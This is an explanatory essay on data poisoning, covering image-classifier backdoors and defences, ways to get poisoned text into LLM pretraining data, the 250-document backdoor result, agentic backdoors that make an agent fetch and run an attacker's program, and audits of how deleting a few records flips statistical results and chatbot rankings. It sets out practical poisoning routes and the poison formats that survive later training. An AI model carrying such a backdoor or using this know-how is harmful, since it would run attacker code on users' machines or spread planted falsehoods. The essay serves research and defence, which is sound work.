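Software can compare features instead. Deep k-NN removes a photo if its label disagrees with the most common label among its nearest neighbours in feature space. In the example, a poisoned dog photo with bird-like features will have mostly birds around it. EPIC removes photos whose gradients are isolated from those of other photos during training, and Meta-Sift is designed to pick out a clean subset.

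SAGE, the method that Han and colleagues propose, starts from 22 photos that an expert has checked: two clean ones from each class and two confirmed poisons. It gives every other photo the score

(w₁g₁ + … + w₂₂g₂₂) / (w₁ + … + w₂₂)

where g is 1 for a confirmed poison and 0 for a clean photo, and the weight w grows with the similarity between the checked photo and the new one. The modeller removes every photo that scores 0.5 or more. The table gives the results for bullseye polytope with pixel changes of up to 16 steps.

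| Defence | Photos removed | Poisons among them (of 500) | Attack success | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 100% | 94.6% |
| SAGE | 832 | 496 | 0% | 93.8% |
| Deep k-NN | 363 | 176 | 0% | 93.9% |
| EPIC | 9,237 | 481 | 15% | 94.6% |
| Meta-Sift | 1,000 | 84 | 35% | 92.4% |

Deep k-NN stopped the attack even though it left almost two-thirds of the poisons in place, which suggests that the attack works only when most of its poisons remain. Each success rate comes from only 20 trials, so even an observed rate of 0% is compatible with a true rate of up to about 14%.

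The results for gradient matching are harder to interpret. SAGE and EPIC both cut the attack's success rate from 95% to 5%, but SAGE removed about 900 photos and EPIC removed 20,000, or 40% of the training set. Deep k-NN removed 225 photos, only 39 of them poisons, yet the attack's success rate still fell to 10%, and the model's accuracy fell from 95% to 90%. Removing 225 of 50,000 photos can't plausibly explain that drop in accuracy, so Han and colleagues may have trained the defended models differently from the undefended one, and some of the protection may come from that difference.

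SAGE also works only if someone finds two poisons first. That is realistic after an incident, when investigators know what they are looking for, but much less so for a modeller with a new data set and no reason to suspect poisoning.

### Backdoors

A backdoor, unlike the attacks on single photos, helps an attacker control the classifier's answer on many inputs. Khan and Abusaqer planted one in the same digit and clothing images, following the BadNets method. They put a white 3 × 3 pixel square in the bottom-right corner of some training images and relabeled those images as class 0. Then they put the square on test images from the other nine classes and counted how many the model assigned to class 0.

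| Data and model | Clean accuracy | Accuracy with 20% of labels flipped | Accuracy with 5% backdoored | Backdoor success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, logistic regression | 90.05% | 83.00% | 90.10% | 98.56% |
| Digits, linear SVM | 84.00% | 79.05% | 83.30% | 99.61% |
| Digits, random forest | 94.75% | 94.00% | 94.80% | 100% |
| Clothing, logistic regression | 82.95% | 77.95% | 82.30% | 96.67% |
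| Clothing, linear SVM | 76.65% | 70.65% | 76.15% | 99.28% |
| Clothing, random forest | 84.55% | 84.35% | 84.55% | 99.22% |

The square works so well because it predicts the label 0 almost perfectly. Handwritten digits hardly ever reach the corner, so nearly every training image with white pixels there has that label. A linear model only has to put a large weight on those nine pixels. The corner is black in clean images, so the weight doesn't affect them and accuracy barely changes. The random forest, which was least affected by flipped labels, learned this pattern as readily as the other models.

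An attacker can succeed by poisoning less than 5% of the training data. When Wang, Li and Wong (2026), in *DSA*, used the BadNets attack on CIFAR-10, poisoning 0.5% of the training photos was enough for a success rate of 100%.

BadNets leaves wrong labels that an inspector could find, but clean-label backdoors use only correctly labeled examples. In the Narcissus attack, the attacker trains a substitute model on public photos and searches for a faint pattern that strongly raises the model's score for the chosen class. The attacker then adds this pattern only to photos that really belong to that class. Han and colleagues found that 500 such photos made the attack succeed 91% of the time. SAGE reduced this to 13%, but three other clean-label backdoors still worked 27% to 46% of the time after cleaning.

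Spectral filtering has a poor record against backdoors. SPECTRE, a more elaborate version, cut Narcissus's success rate to 12% in the same tests but left those of the other three backdoors at 56% to 90%. In *SoK*, Abad, Krček and colleagues (2025) reviewed 183 papers on backdoor defences and ran more than 3,000 experiments. In their tests, spectral filtering often kept the model accurate but left the backdoor working.

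Abad and colleagues also found that a defence's success on small data sets doesn't reliably predict its success on large ones. More than 73% of the defences in their review had been tested on MNIST or CIFAR-10, but only about 20% on ImageNet-1K, which has over a million photos in 1,000 classes. When they ran 16 defences themselves, only Meta-Sift worked on ImageNet-1K, with attack success of 1% or less and accuracy between 66% and 80%. The others either left the backdoor working or ruined the model. But Meta-Sift reduced accuracy to below 10% on the smaller CIFAR-100 when the attack was Narcissus. Abad and colleagues couldn't run Narcissus at a comparable strength on ImageNet-1K, because a whole class there makes up only about 0.1% of the photos.

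### Repair with a small clean set

A modeller who can't find the poisoned examples can still try to repair the finished model by training it a little further on examples known to be clean. Wang and colleagues tested this with a clean set equal to 2% of the training data. On CIFAR-10, the success rate of the BadNets attack fell from 100% to between 0% and 5%. Across six known attacks and four data sets, no backdoor had a success rate above 14% after the repair, and most were below 2%. Accuracy usually fell by a few points, but in one case it fell by 15. An attack that Wang and colleagues designed themselves still had success rates between 32% and 100% after the same repair.

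The larger difficulty is obtaining a clean set. For CIFAR-10, 2% means 1,000 photos. If 1% of the data is poisoned, a random thousand will contain about ten poisons, and inspectors who miss 86% of them will leave eight or nine. Han and colleagues cite a study in which five defences that rely on a trusted set all failed when less than 1% of that set was poisoned. These weren't the repair methods that Wang and colleagues tested, and inspectors would spot a white square much more easily than a clean-label poison. Still, a modeller should collect the clean set from a separate, trusted source instead of picking it out of the suspect data.

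### Limiting what any record can do

Robust training leaves the poison in the data and tries to reduce its effect. *Not All Poisons are Created Equal* (2022) lists several methods, including heavy random cropping and distortion of the training photos, voting among several models, and a cap on the gradient each record contributes. In experiments by Abad and colleagues, PDB, a method that changes the training procedure, was among the best on small data sets. On CIFAR-100 it cut the success rate of simple visible triggers to 1% or less, but it didn't carry over to ImageNet-1K.

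Differential privacy guarantees a limit on each record's influence. It is meant to stop a model from revealing who was in the training data, and the usual method caps every record's gradient and adds random noise. In the simplest version, adding or removing one record changes the probability of any outcome by a factor of at most eᵃ, where a smaller a means stronger privacy. For k records, the factor is at most eᵏᵃ.

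With a = 0.1, ten poisoned records can raise the probability of a particular wrong answer from 1% to at most 2.7%. With 500 poisoned records, or 1% of CIFAR-10, the factor is e⁵⁰, which is too large to give a useful bound. Differential privacy therefore gives a useful guarantee only against a handful of records, although the added noise may help against more in practice. The guarantee covers removed records as well as added ones, so it also limits the effect of omission when only a few records are missing.

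No single method handles every attack, so combining several would make sense. In *Landseer*, Sharma, Torres-Arias and colleagues (2026) set out to test combinations of 35 published defences against poisoning and other threats. Eleven had no public code. Of the 20 that had official code and worked on images, six had bugs that the researchers couldn't fix. They tested 11 of the remaining 14 on CIFAR-10, in more than 700 combinations.

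Removing outliers before training didn't conflict with differential privacy during training. Combining it with adversarial training, in which the modeller trains on deliberately distorted inputs, improved both defences by more than five points. Adversarial training conflicted with removing backdoors from the finished model. Watermarking also conflicted with backdoor removal, unsurprisingly, since a watermark can itself be a harmless backdoor that the owner plants to prove ownership. Swapping the order of outlier removal and watermarking before training changed the watermark's accuracy by more than five points.

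These results show which defences can run together without weakening each other, but not whether a combination would stop an attacker who had prepared for every defence in it, as Koh and colleagues did for outlier filters.

### When every record looks normal

*Not All Poisons are Created Equal* points out that filters of this kind depend on the poisons lying far from the clean data. The distance may be in the inputs, the learned features or the gradients, but the filter needs a false record that differs measurably from the true ones.

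Mohus and colleagues describe an attack that nearly removes that difference. They apply it to models that generate images, but the arithmetic holds for any table. Suppose a table has 100 patients. Half took a drug, half recovered, and the two are unrelated, so there are 25 patients in each of the four combinations. An attacker changes the drug entry for ten patients. Five who recovered without the drug are now listed as having taken it, and five who took it and didn't recover are now listed as not having taken it. The table still has 50 patients on the drug and 50 recoveries, and no individual record looks odd, but the correlation between drug and recovery has risen from 0 to 0.2.

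To notice this, the modeller would have to know how often each pair of features should occur together. With 1,000 yes-or-no features, there are almost 500,000 pairs to check. Comparing the data with the patients' original files would still reveal ten false entries.

An attacker who can only delete records can produce part of the same effect. Removing five patients who recovered without the drug and five who took it without recovering leaves 90 patients. As before, half took the drug and half recovered, but the correlation between taking the drug and recovering is now 0.11. As with any omission, a filter has no false record to find, and it can't restore the ten missing patients by discarding more.

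A trusted sample from elsewhere could reveal the problem, but it would need more than 300 patients for a correlation of 0.11 to stand out clearly from chance. Counting the records is much easier. Mohus and colleagues propose a scale of stealth in which attacks that change the number of records are the easiest to detect, because the modeller only has to know how many there should be. Masking entries instead of deleting records leaves that number unchanged, so a count would not detect it.

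## How much poisoned text does a large language model need to see?

Most of the attacks on image classifiers described above poisoned between 0.5% and 5% of the training set. Poisoning that share of a large language model's training data would be very hard. These models start with pretraining, in which they learn to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in text that comes mostly from the public web. One of the models below was trained on 260 billion tokens, and 1% of that is 2.6 billion tokens, or more than a million documents. Larger models are trained on more data, so they are safer if an attacker needs to poison a fixed share of it, but not if a fixed number of documents is enough.

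### Ways into the training data

Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, described two ways for an outsider to place content in a training set. The first exploits data sets that are distributed as lists of web addresses. The maintainer visits each address once, but every modeller downloads the content again later, when some of the domains have expired and anyone can buy them. In 2023, controlling the 0.01% of LAION-400M mentioned earlier would have cost $60. For $1,000, an attacker could have controlled between 0.02% and 0.79% of each of the ten image data sets they examined.

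The second way applies to text. Volunteers revert vandalism on Wikipedia within minutes on average, but training sets use periodic snapshots. The snapshot software visits articles in a predictable order, so an attacker can edit an article just before the software reaches it. The false version then stays in the snapshot even after volunteers correct the live page.

Carlini and colleagues warned the maintainers of all ten data sets, and six now publish a hash of each file, a short code that changes if the file does. They also warned Wikipedia and recommended that it take snapshots in random order or delay new edits. But a hash can't help if the content was already poisoned when the maintainer first collected it.

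Comment sections offer a route of that kind. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated how often a planted comment would end up in a training set. They took 181,857 pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web that supplies much of the text for pretraining, and found comments on 3.4% of them. In stored copies of those pages they replaced real comments with their own text, so no live site was affected. The software that extracts text from web pages kept 71.9% of the planted comments. The filters behind Dolma 3, an open training set, then let through 5.5% of the pages. The chance that an attempt on a random page succeeds is therefore

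0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013, or 0.13%

At that rate, an attacker would have to try about 190,000 pages to get 250 into the training set, which Graf and colleagues consider feasible with automated commenting. The true rate may be lower, since some sites block bots in ways that can't be detected from a stored page. Advertisements also put outsiders' text on other people's pages, but they don't work for this purpose because Common Crawl saves a page before its advertisements load.

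Some developers also have a language model rewrite web text before training on it. In tests by Graf and colleagues, rewriting removed gibberish and repeated instructions, but about two-thirds of planted false claims survived.

### The 250-document result

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested whether an attack's success depends on the share or the number of poisoned documents in the training data. The team, mainly from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch. They trained every size on about 20 tokens per parameter, a common rule for getting the most out of a given amount of computing power, and also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double that amount. They scattered 100, 250 or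 500 poisoned documents at random through the data and repeated every combination three times, which made 72 models.

The poisoned documents planted a backdoor that made the model produce gibberish when it saw a trigger phrase. Each document began with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by the trigger and then several hundred random tokens. To test a model, the researchers gave it 300 openings of ordinary documents, with and without the trigger, and measured the perplexity of what it wrote. Perplexity is low for predictable text and high for random text. They counted the attack as successful if the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50, because the text was noticeably degraded at that point.

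The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents, but with 250 it worked at every model size and raised perplexity by more than 200. The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens each, so 250 of them contain 420,000 tokens. The table shows what share of the training data that is.

| Parameters | Training tokens | Poisoned share | One poisoned token in |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% | 29,000 |
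| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.0011% | 95,000 |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% | 333,000 |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% | 619,000 |

The same 250 documents worked on the largest model, even though it was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The runs with half and double the data suggest that the amount of clean text matters little, because it varied fourfold while model size stayed the same, with little effect on the result. This is evidence against the possibility that extra clean text weakened the attack but larger models offset this by learning faster from few examples. Clean text probably has little effect because it doesn't contain the trigger, so it can't contradict the rule that gibberish follows the trigger. Similarly, clean digits in the BadNets attack had a black corner, so they didn't contradict the rule the model learned for the white square.

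Souly and colleagues found the same pattern in two other settings. They continued training a half-trained model with 6.9 billion parameters on partly poisoned data that taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger. The poisoned share ranged from 0.1% to 5%, but the attack's success depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model had seen. The model needed more of them when many fell into the same batch (the examples processed in one training step). They also fine-tuned a finished chatbot (trained it further on a smaller, specialised data set) to obey harmful requests that included a trigger. Raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 hardly changed the result.

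The main limitation is that these behaviours are simple. Almost any random output counts as gibberish, so the model has very little to learn. Souly and colleagues tried only three quantities of poisoned documents, and 250 was the smallest that worked. Their largest model had 13 billion parameters, far fewer than leading commercial models have. They also report that the behaviours they planted in pretraining did not last through the later training that turns a model into a chatbot.

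### Does the count matter for other aims?

A backdoor depends on a trigger that doesn't appear in clean text. An attacker who wants to change a model's output about a well-known company lacks this advantage, because the clean data also mention the company. Graf and colleagues planted preferences, such as one for Boeing over Airbus, in models with 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters. They measured how often each model gave the higher probability to the answer the attacker wanted. In the table, the gain is the difference between the poisoned model and a clean model of the same size, before any later training. The token counts are calculated from a training set of about 40 tokens per parameter.

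| Parameters | Poisoned share | Poisoned tokens | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million | 0.01% | 260,000 | 9.5 points |
| 1.3 billion | 0.001% | 520,000 | 11.2 points |
| 65 million | 0.1% | 2.6 million | 18.6 points |
| 1.3 billion | 0.01% | 5.2 million | 18.7 points |

The larger model reached about the same gain with a tenth of the share of poisoned text, though it saw twice as many poisoned tokens. So the number of poisoned tokens again seems to matter more than their share, even without a trigger.

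*Phantom Transfer* (2026) gives a reason not to treat the constant number as a general law. Researchers fine-tuned a model on poisoned examples that targeted Catholicism and counted how often it mentioned the subject. Doubling the poisoned examples from 2,000 to 4,000 made no difference when the clean examples also doubled, from 3,000 to 6,000, which kept the poisoned share at 40%. However, the two sets differed in size only by a factor of two, while Souly and colleagues varied the clean fine-tuning data by a factor of 100.

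For an attacker who only wants to make a model worse overall, the share clearly matters. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, corrupted a share ε of the pretraining text and measured the relative increase in perplexity on clean text, Δ. A simple argument predicts how Δ should grow. As in the gradient formula above, the fitted parameters move by an amount proportional to ε. The loss is flat at the clean optimum, so a small move raises it only in proportion to the square of the distance:

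Δ ≈ Cε²

Halving the corrupted share should then cut the damage to a quarter. In Halder and colleagues' training runs, Δ did follow a power of ε, but the exponent wasn't a whole number and changed with model size and training time. They proved that the smooth argument can't produce such an exponent. They suggest that rare, extreme examples in the data are responsible, but for real language models this is only a hypothesis.

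Medical misinformation has received special attention because a wrong answer can injure someone. *Data Security in Large Language Models* (Chen, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) cites an attack by Alber and colleagues (2025) in which poisoning 0.001% of the training tokens was enough to make a medical model's answers worse. That is six times the share that 250 documents make up in the training data of the 13-billion-parameter model above. We would need to see the same attack on training sets of different sizes to know whether the harm depends on the share of poisoned text or the number of poisoned documents.

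### What survives later training

Few people use a model straight after pretraining. Developers then train it on example conversations (supervised fine-tuning), and often on pairs of answers in which one is marked as better (preference training). They usually choose this data carefully, so the effect of an outsider's poisoned text has to last through further training on clean data.

Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024), in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, ran the first experiments on this question. They trained models with 600 million to 7 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, of which 0.1% were poisoned, then gave them both kinds of later training. Three of the four attacks still had a measurable effect. They made models produce gibberish after a trigger, repeat a confidential prompt after a trigger, or prefer one product or false fact over another. The fourth attack, meant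 to make models obey harmful requests, did not. The gibberish attack was the most durable. Some models still produced gibberish for up to 100% of prompts containing the trigger, and the effect remained measurable with only 0.001% of the data poisoned.

The gibberish backdoor in this experiment therefore lasted, while Souly and colleagues report that their pretraining attacks did not. The difference may be due to format, because Zhang and colleagues wrote their poison as conversations between a user and an assistant, which resemble the way people later use the model. It may also be due to the amount of poison. Even 0.001% of 100 billion tokens is a million tokens, more than twice as many as in 250 documents.

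In experiments by Graf and colleagues, supervised fine-tuning removed most of the effect of planted preferences, especially in larger models. With 0.1% of the tokens poisoned, the gain fell from 18.6 to 7.4 points in the smallest model and from 19.0 to 2.6 points in the largest.

In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) found the opposite trend for a more dangerous behaviour. They trained agents, models that carry out tasks by running commands on the user's computer. The backdoor made the agent download a program from the attacker's server and run it. One trigger was a rare string of symbols, which the attacker would have to place somewhere the agent reads. The other was any file path containing a certain company's name, which could appear in an ordinary request from that company's staff.

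They also compared two ways of writing the poison. Some documents imitated conversations in which an assistant runs the command. Others stated the rule in ordinary prose as a fact about how a system works, for example in a note about a software change. The poison consisted of about half a million documents and made up 0.1% of 100 billion tokens. All later training was clean and included a final stage that rewarded the agent for completing tasks. The table shows the results for the prose documents, averaged over three training runs.

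| Parameters | Path trigger, single attempt | Path trigger, at least once in 32 | Rare string, single attempt | Rare string, at least once in 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 0.7% | 13.1% | 0.1% | 2.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 10.9% | 51.9% | 0.4% | 4.0% |
| 4 billion | 50.9% | 92.7% | 1.8% | 10.5% |

The chance of at least one success in 32 attempts is the relevant figure for an attacker who can wait, because a widely used agent encounters the trigger many times. The single-attempt figures better reflect the risk to one user. Results also varied a lot between runs. For the 1.7-billion-parameter model with the path trigger, the 32-attempt figure ranged from 24% to 84%.

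Imitation conversations worked much less well, with 3.2% for the path trigger in the largest model. Hu and colleagues suggest that later training on clean conversations overwrites a learned pattern of reply but not a learned "fact". This would also explain why the prose worked even though it looked nothing like the agent's later conversations. *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* (2026) likewise found, in experiments on software-engineering agents, that how an attacker plants a backdoor can affect whether it survives clean training.

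Hu and colleagues also tried 250 documents, in five runs with different model sizes and triggers. The backdoor didn't work in any of them after the clean training. With 2,500 documents it worked on at most 1.4% of prompts, even with 32 attempts at each. Souly and colleagues' result therefore doesn't carry over to a complex behaviour that has to survive later training.

We don't yet know whether a complex behaviour needs a larger but still constant number of documents. Hu and colleagues planted 50,000 documents with the rare-string trigger in each of three models' training sets, which were larger for larger models. The success rates in 32 attempts were 0.6% for the smallest model, 20.8% for the middle one and 0.8% for the largest. If only the number of planted documents mattered, the rates should have been similar. But each rate comes from a single run, and the results vary too much to settle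 the question.

### When clean data strengthens the poison

In the experiments described so far, adding clean data either weakened an attack or made little difference. *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) reports cases in which the attack worked only because of the clean data.

The main experiment by Clarke and colleagues relies on subliminal learning, in which a model picks up a trait from another model's output even though the output doesn't show the trait. This works when both models start from the same parameters. The researchers told a model to answer everything in German and had it continue lists of numbers for a user called Michael. The resulting 5,000 lists contained no German. A second copy of the model, fine-tuned only on these lists, never answered ordinary questions in German. The researchers then fine-tuned another copy on the same lists plus 100,000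 that the original model had written for other users without the German instruction. This copy answered in German 72% of the time when the question mentioned Michael, and never when it didn't.

Training on the 5,000 poisoned lists for just as many steps produced no German, so longer training was not the cause. Using 20 times as many poisoned lists without clean ones produced at most 4% German. The same pattern appeared in other settings, some unrelated to subliminal learning.

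| Planted behaviour | Poison alone | With clean data |
|---|---|---|
| Answering Michael in German | 0% | 72.0% |
| Answering Michael like someone from the 19th century, after training on outdated bird names | 8.1% | 71.9% |
| Harmful or hostile answers under a system prompt that asks only for a passing grade | 6.7% | 15.7% |
| Classifying other digits with a white patch as 7 | 9.8% | 60.5% |

In the third row, clean examples replaced four-fifths of the poisoned ones, so the total number of examples stayed the same, yet the effect still more than doubled.

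Every poisoned example contains both the number task and the name Michael, so the model can connect German with either. The task is a much larger part of the input than the name, so connecting German with the task requires a smaller change to the model, and training favours small changes. The German then never appears in answers to ordinary questions, which don't contain the task. The clean examples contain the task but neither Michael nor German, so they rule out the task as the cause and leave only the name.

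Clarke and colleagues turned this into a small regression model. With n_p poisoned and n_c clean examples, the share of the trait that appears when a question contains the trigger is

L = 1 / (1 + c/n_p + c/(a + q × n_c))

Here q measures how closely the clean examples resemble the poisoned ones, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for the same task. The constants a and c describe how hard it is for training to connect the trait with the task and with the trigger, respectively, and a is much smaller than c. With illustrative values of a = 50 and c = 1,500, L is 3% for 5,000 poisoned examples and no clean ones. Adding 100,000 closely matching clean examples raises L to 76%, while adding unrelated ones leaves it at 3%. With only 100 poisoned examples, L is only about 6% even with the matching clean data, so the attacker still needs a minimum number of poisoned examples.

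The experiments mostly agree with this. The German disappeared when the researchers removed the names from all examples, and also when they replaced all the clean lists with general instruction data. But contrary to the formula, one of the two language models did learn the trait from poison alone once it had about 50,000 examples.

The formula may also help to explain why clean data seemed to make no difference in Souly and colleagues' experiments. For every harmful request with a trigger in their fine-tuning sets, they included one without a trigger that the model refused. The sets therefore already showed the contrast between requests with and without the trigger, so more clean examples on other subjects could add little to it.

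These findings may not generalise, because Clarke and colleagues fine-tuned only two small language models, with 4 billion and 8 billion parameters, on data they had made themselves, and did not test pretraining. But a modeller can no longer assume that mixing a suspicious batch with plenty of clean data makes it safer, or that a batch is harmless because a model trained on it alone behaves well. Balcells Obeso and colleagues (2026) also showed in *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* that training data can pass safety screening and still make a model misaligned.

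### Attempts outside the laboratory

In 2023, Carlini and colleagues knew of no real attack that had poisoned a web-scale data set. The best-known suspected attempt since then is the Pravda network, a large group of websites that republish pro-Russian stories in many languages. The American Sunlight Project, a US non-profit, argued in early 2025 that the sites attract few human readers and may exist largely to get their stories into AI training data. The group inferred this motive from how the sites look and how much they publish.

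Some evidence suggests that the stories reach chatbots. In March 2025, NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, tested ten leading chatbots on false claims from the network and reported that the chatbots repeated the claims about a third of the time. Several cited the network's articles as sources, which suggests that they found them by searching the web while answering. A chatbot can do that without having trained on the articles. To show an effect on training, a tester would have to turn web search off and compare the model with one trained on the same data without the network's pages. Normally, only a developer could make that comparison.

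## How many true records must disappear before a result changes?

Souly and colleagues planted a backdoor with 250 false documents. An attacker who can only delete records has to find true records whose absence changes the result. The number needed depends on how much a few records influence the result. In a trial of small loans that covered 16,561 households in Mexico, deleting a single household reverses the sign of the estimated effect on profit.

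### The first-order effect of a deletion

The gradient through the learner's optimum gives a quick estimate of what a deletion does. Give record n a weight w_n, which is 1 while the record is in the table and 0 once it has gone. The modeller then minimises

w₁ × J(x₁; θ) + … + w_N × J(x_N; θ)

Let g_n be the slope of the loss on record n at the fitted parameters θ̂, and let H be the curvature of the whole sum. Implicit differentiation gives

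dθ̂/dw_n = −H⁻¹g_n

Deleting a set S lowers each weight in it from 1 to 0, so the parameters change by approximately

H⁻¹ × (the sum of g_n over the records in S)

An analyst usually cares about one number, such as the effect of a treatment. The derivative of that number with respect to w_n is the record's influence, ψ_n, and deleting S changes the number by about minus the sum of the influences in S. For a mean,

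ψ_n = (x_n − mean) / N

For the slope of a regression on one variable with mean zero,

ψ_n = x_n × e_n / (x₁² + … + x_N²)

where e_n is the record's vertical distance from the fitted line. A record therefore has a large influence on the slope only if it has both an unusual x and a poor fit.

Broderick, Giordano and Meager (2020), in *An Automatic Finite-Sample Robustness Metric*, built an audit on this approximation. The analyst computes every record's influence, sorts the records, and marks them from the top until the predicted change is large enough to flip the sign of the estimate or the outcome of a significance test. The analyst then deletes the marked records and fits the model again. Trying every possible set of records would take far too long. A table of 400 records has about a billion sets of four, so refitting the model without each set would take about 33 years at one second per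 fit.

If the result flips in the second fit, it is certainly fragile, because the analyst has found a set of records whose removal overturns it. A smaller set may also be enough. Complete-case analysis drops any record with a missing entry, so blanking one entry in each marked record would have the same effect as deleting those records.

### Why a larger sample doesn't help

Suppose a table holds 1,000 normally distributed values with a mean of 0.05 and a standard deviation of 1, so they add up to 50. The 20 largest typically add up to 49.4 and the 21 largest to 51.4, so deleting the 21 largest, about 2% of the table, turns the mean negative. Deleting 21 values at random would typically move the mean by only 0.005.

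Collecting more data of the same kind makes the mean more precise, but the attacker still has to delete only about 2%.

| Values | Standard errors between the mean and zero | Deletions that turn the mean negative |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1.6 | 21 |
| 10,000 | 5 | about 200 |
| 100,000 | 16 | about 2,000 |

Broderick and colleagues explain this by splitting the problem into three quantities. The signal Δ is how far the estimate has to move, here 0.05. The noise σ is the standard error multiplied by √N, here 1. The shape T(α) is the largest change, in units of σ, that deleting a share α can cause. To first order, deleting that share overturns the result if

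Δ/σ ≤ T(α)

The sample size doesn't appear in this condition. For normally distributed influences, T is 0.027 at α = 1%, and no distribution can push it above 0.0995. The standard error, σ/√N, describes how much the estimate would vary between random samples. It shrinks towards zero as the table grows, but T(α) doesn't change. The audit instead describes how much the worst possible choice of deletions could change the estimate from this sample.

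A stronger signal makes a result harder to change. If the mean were 0.5 instead of 0.05, the attacker would have to delete about 30% of the values. A finding that an effect is *not* significant lacks this protection, because in a large enough table, deleting any fixed share of the records, however small, can make the effect significant.

### Fragile results in economics

Broderick and colleagues audited several well-known economic studies. In one, Oregon held a lottery in 2008 for places in Medicaid, the US public health insurance programme for people on low incomes, and researchers later surveyed winners and losers about their health. In another, poor households in some Mexican villages received cash, and researchers measured their consumption and that of their better-off neighbours. All the estimates in the table were statistically significant before any deletion.

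| Estimated effect | Deletions that flip the sign | Deletions that remove significance |
|---|---|---|
| Medicaid on not being in poor health | 155 (0.66%) | 100 (0.43%) |
| Medicaid on days without health problems limiting activities | 73 (0.33%) | 10 (0.05%) |
| Cash transfers on poor households, second period | 345 (3.58%) | 146 (1.52%) |
| Cash transfers on their neighbours, second period | 21 (0.55%) | 3 (0.08%) |

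For most of the seven Medicaid outcomes, deleting less than 1% of the records could produce a significant effect in the opposite direction. The signal-to-noise condition roughly predicts these figures. The estimated effect on a measure of depression was 3.1 standard errors from zero in a table of about 23,000 people, so Δ/σ was 3.1/√23,000, or about 0.02. If influences were normally distributed, an attacker would have to delete about 0.7% of the records to flip the sign, compared with the 0.53% found in the audit.

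Removing outliers beforehand doesn't solve the problem. The cash-transfer study had already excluded consumption values above 10,000, all of them from better-off households, yet its estimates for those households were the fragile ones.

The Mexican loan trial is a more extreme but less worrying case, because its original estimate was too uncertain for anyone to conclude much from the sign. The estimated effect on profit was −4.55 dollars per fortnight, with a standard error of 5.88. Deleting one household changed the estimate to +0.40 and cut the standard error to 3.19, so that household alone accounted for about 70% of the estimate's variance. However, deleting 15 households, less than 0.1% of the records, produced a statistically significant gain of 7.03 dollars. An attacker who withheld those records could therefore make an inconclusive trial look like evidence that the loans work.

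### Two votes on a chatbot leaderboard

The same audit works on rankings. Chatbot Arena is a website where visitors see two chatbots' answers to the same question and vote for the better one. It ranks the chatbots with the Bradley–Terry model, which gives chatbot i a score θ_i and assumes that

probability that i beats j = 1 / (1 + e^(θ_j − θ_i))

The fitted scores are the ones that make the recorded votes most probable. A tie counts as half a win and half a loss.

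Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences*, looked for votes whose deletion would change the top of such rankings. They compared each model in the top group with each model outside it, starting with the closest pair. For each pair, they ranked all votes by their influence on the gap between the two scores, deleted the most influential ones and recalculated the scores. A check on about 50,000 votes took less than three minutes on a personal computer.

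Deleting two votes from a historical set of 57,477 was enough to replace GPT-4-0125-preview with GPT-4-1106-preview at the top of the ranking. In both votes, GPT-4-1106-preview had lost to a chatbot ranked below 40th. Such upsets affect scores strongly because each vote's pull on a score is proportional to the difference between the outcome and its predicted probability. A defeat with a predicted probability of 5% pulls the loser's score down almost twice as hard as a defeat by an equal opponent.

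| Ranking | Votes or matches | Deletions that change first place | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena, human votes | 57,477 | 2 | 0.003% |
| NBA basketball | 109,892 | 17 | 0.015% |
| Chatbot Arena, votes by an AI judge | 49,938 | 9 | 0.018% |
| Vision Arena, human votes | 29,845 | 28 | 0.094% |
| Search Arena, human votes | 24,469 | 61 | 0.25% |
| MT-bench, votes by an AI judge | 2,400 | 40 | 1.67% |
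| MT-bench, human votes | 3,355 | 92 | 2.74% |

Huang and colleagues suggest that MT-bench was more robust because experts judged the answers to 80 carefully designed questions. That can't be the whole explanation, since the ranking was also fairly robust with an AI judge. The gap between the leaders probably matters too. MT-bench compares only six models, and its top two came from different companies. The top two in Chatbot Arena were versions of the same model released a few months apart. If two chatbots are almost equally good, a few votes will decide their order, however good the judging is.

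Visitors to the site can add votes but can't delete other people's. Huang and colleagues cite work in which a few hundred planted votes among 1.7 million significantly changed the top rankings. The site's operator can delete votes, and a filter against careless or malicious voting might well remove a vote for the 43rd-ranked chatbot over the second-ranked one, unintentionally changing which chatbot ranks first.

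### Records the ranking misses

The audit relies on a straight-line approximation, which works poorly for records with high leverage, meaning records so far from the rest that they pull the fitted line towards themselves. For example, suppose we fit a line through the origin to eleven records. Ten have x = 1 and y = −1, and the eleventh has x = 10 and y = 10. The fitted slope is 0.82. The distant record pulls the line close to itself, so its influence looks small. The approximation predicts that removing it would lower the slope to 0.65, but the slope would actually fall to −1.

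In least-squares regression, the exact effect of deleting one record is the first-order effect divided by 1 − h, where h is the record's leverage. Here h is 100/110, so the first-order effect is too small by a factor of 11. None of the other ten records pushes the slope up, so the audit would predict that no set of deletions can make the slope negative, even though deleting this one record does.

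Adding a second copy of the distant record makes the slope 0.90. Deleting either copy lowers it only to 0.82, because the other copy still pulls the line toward it, but deleting both lowers it to −1. Statisticians call this effect masking, which is different from the masking of entries. *Most Influential Subset Selection* (2024) describes it as a known obstacle to finding several outliers, along with swamping, in which outliers make ordinary records look suspicious.

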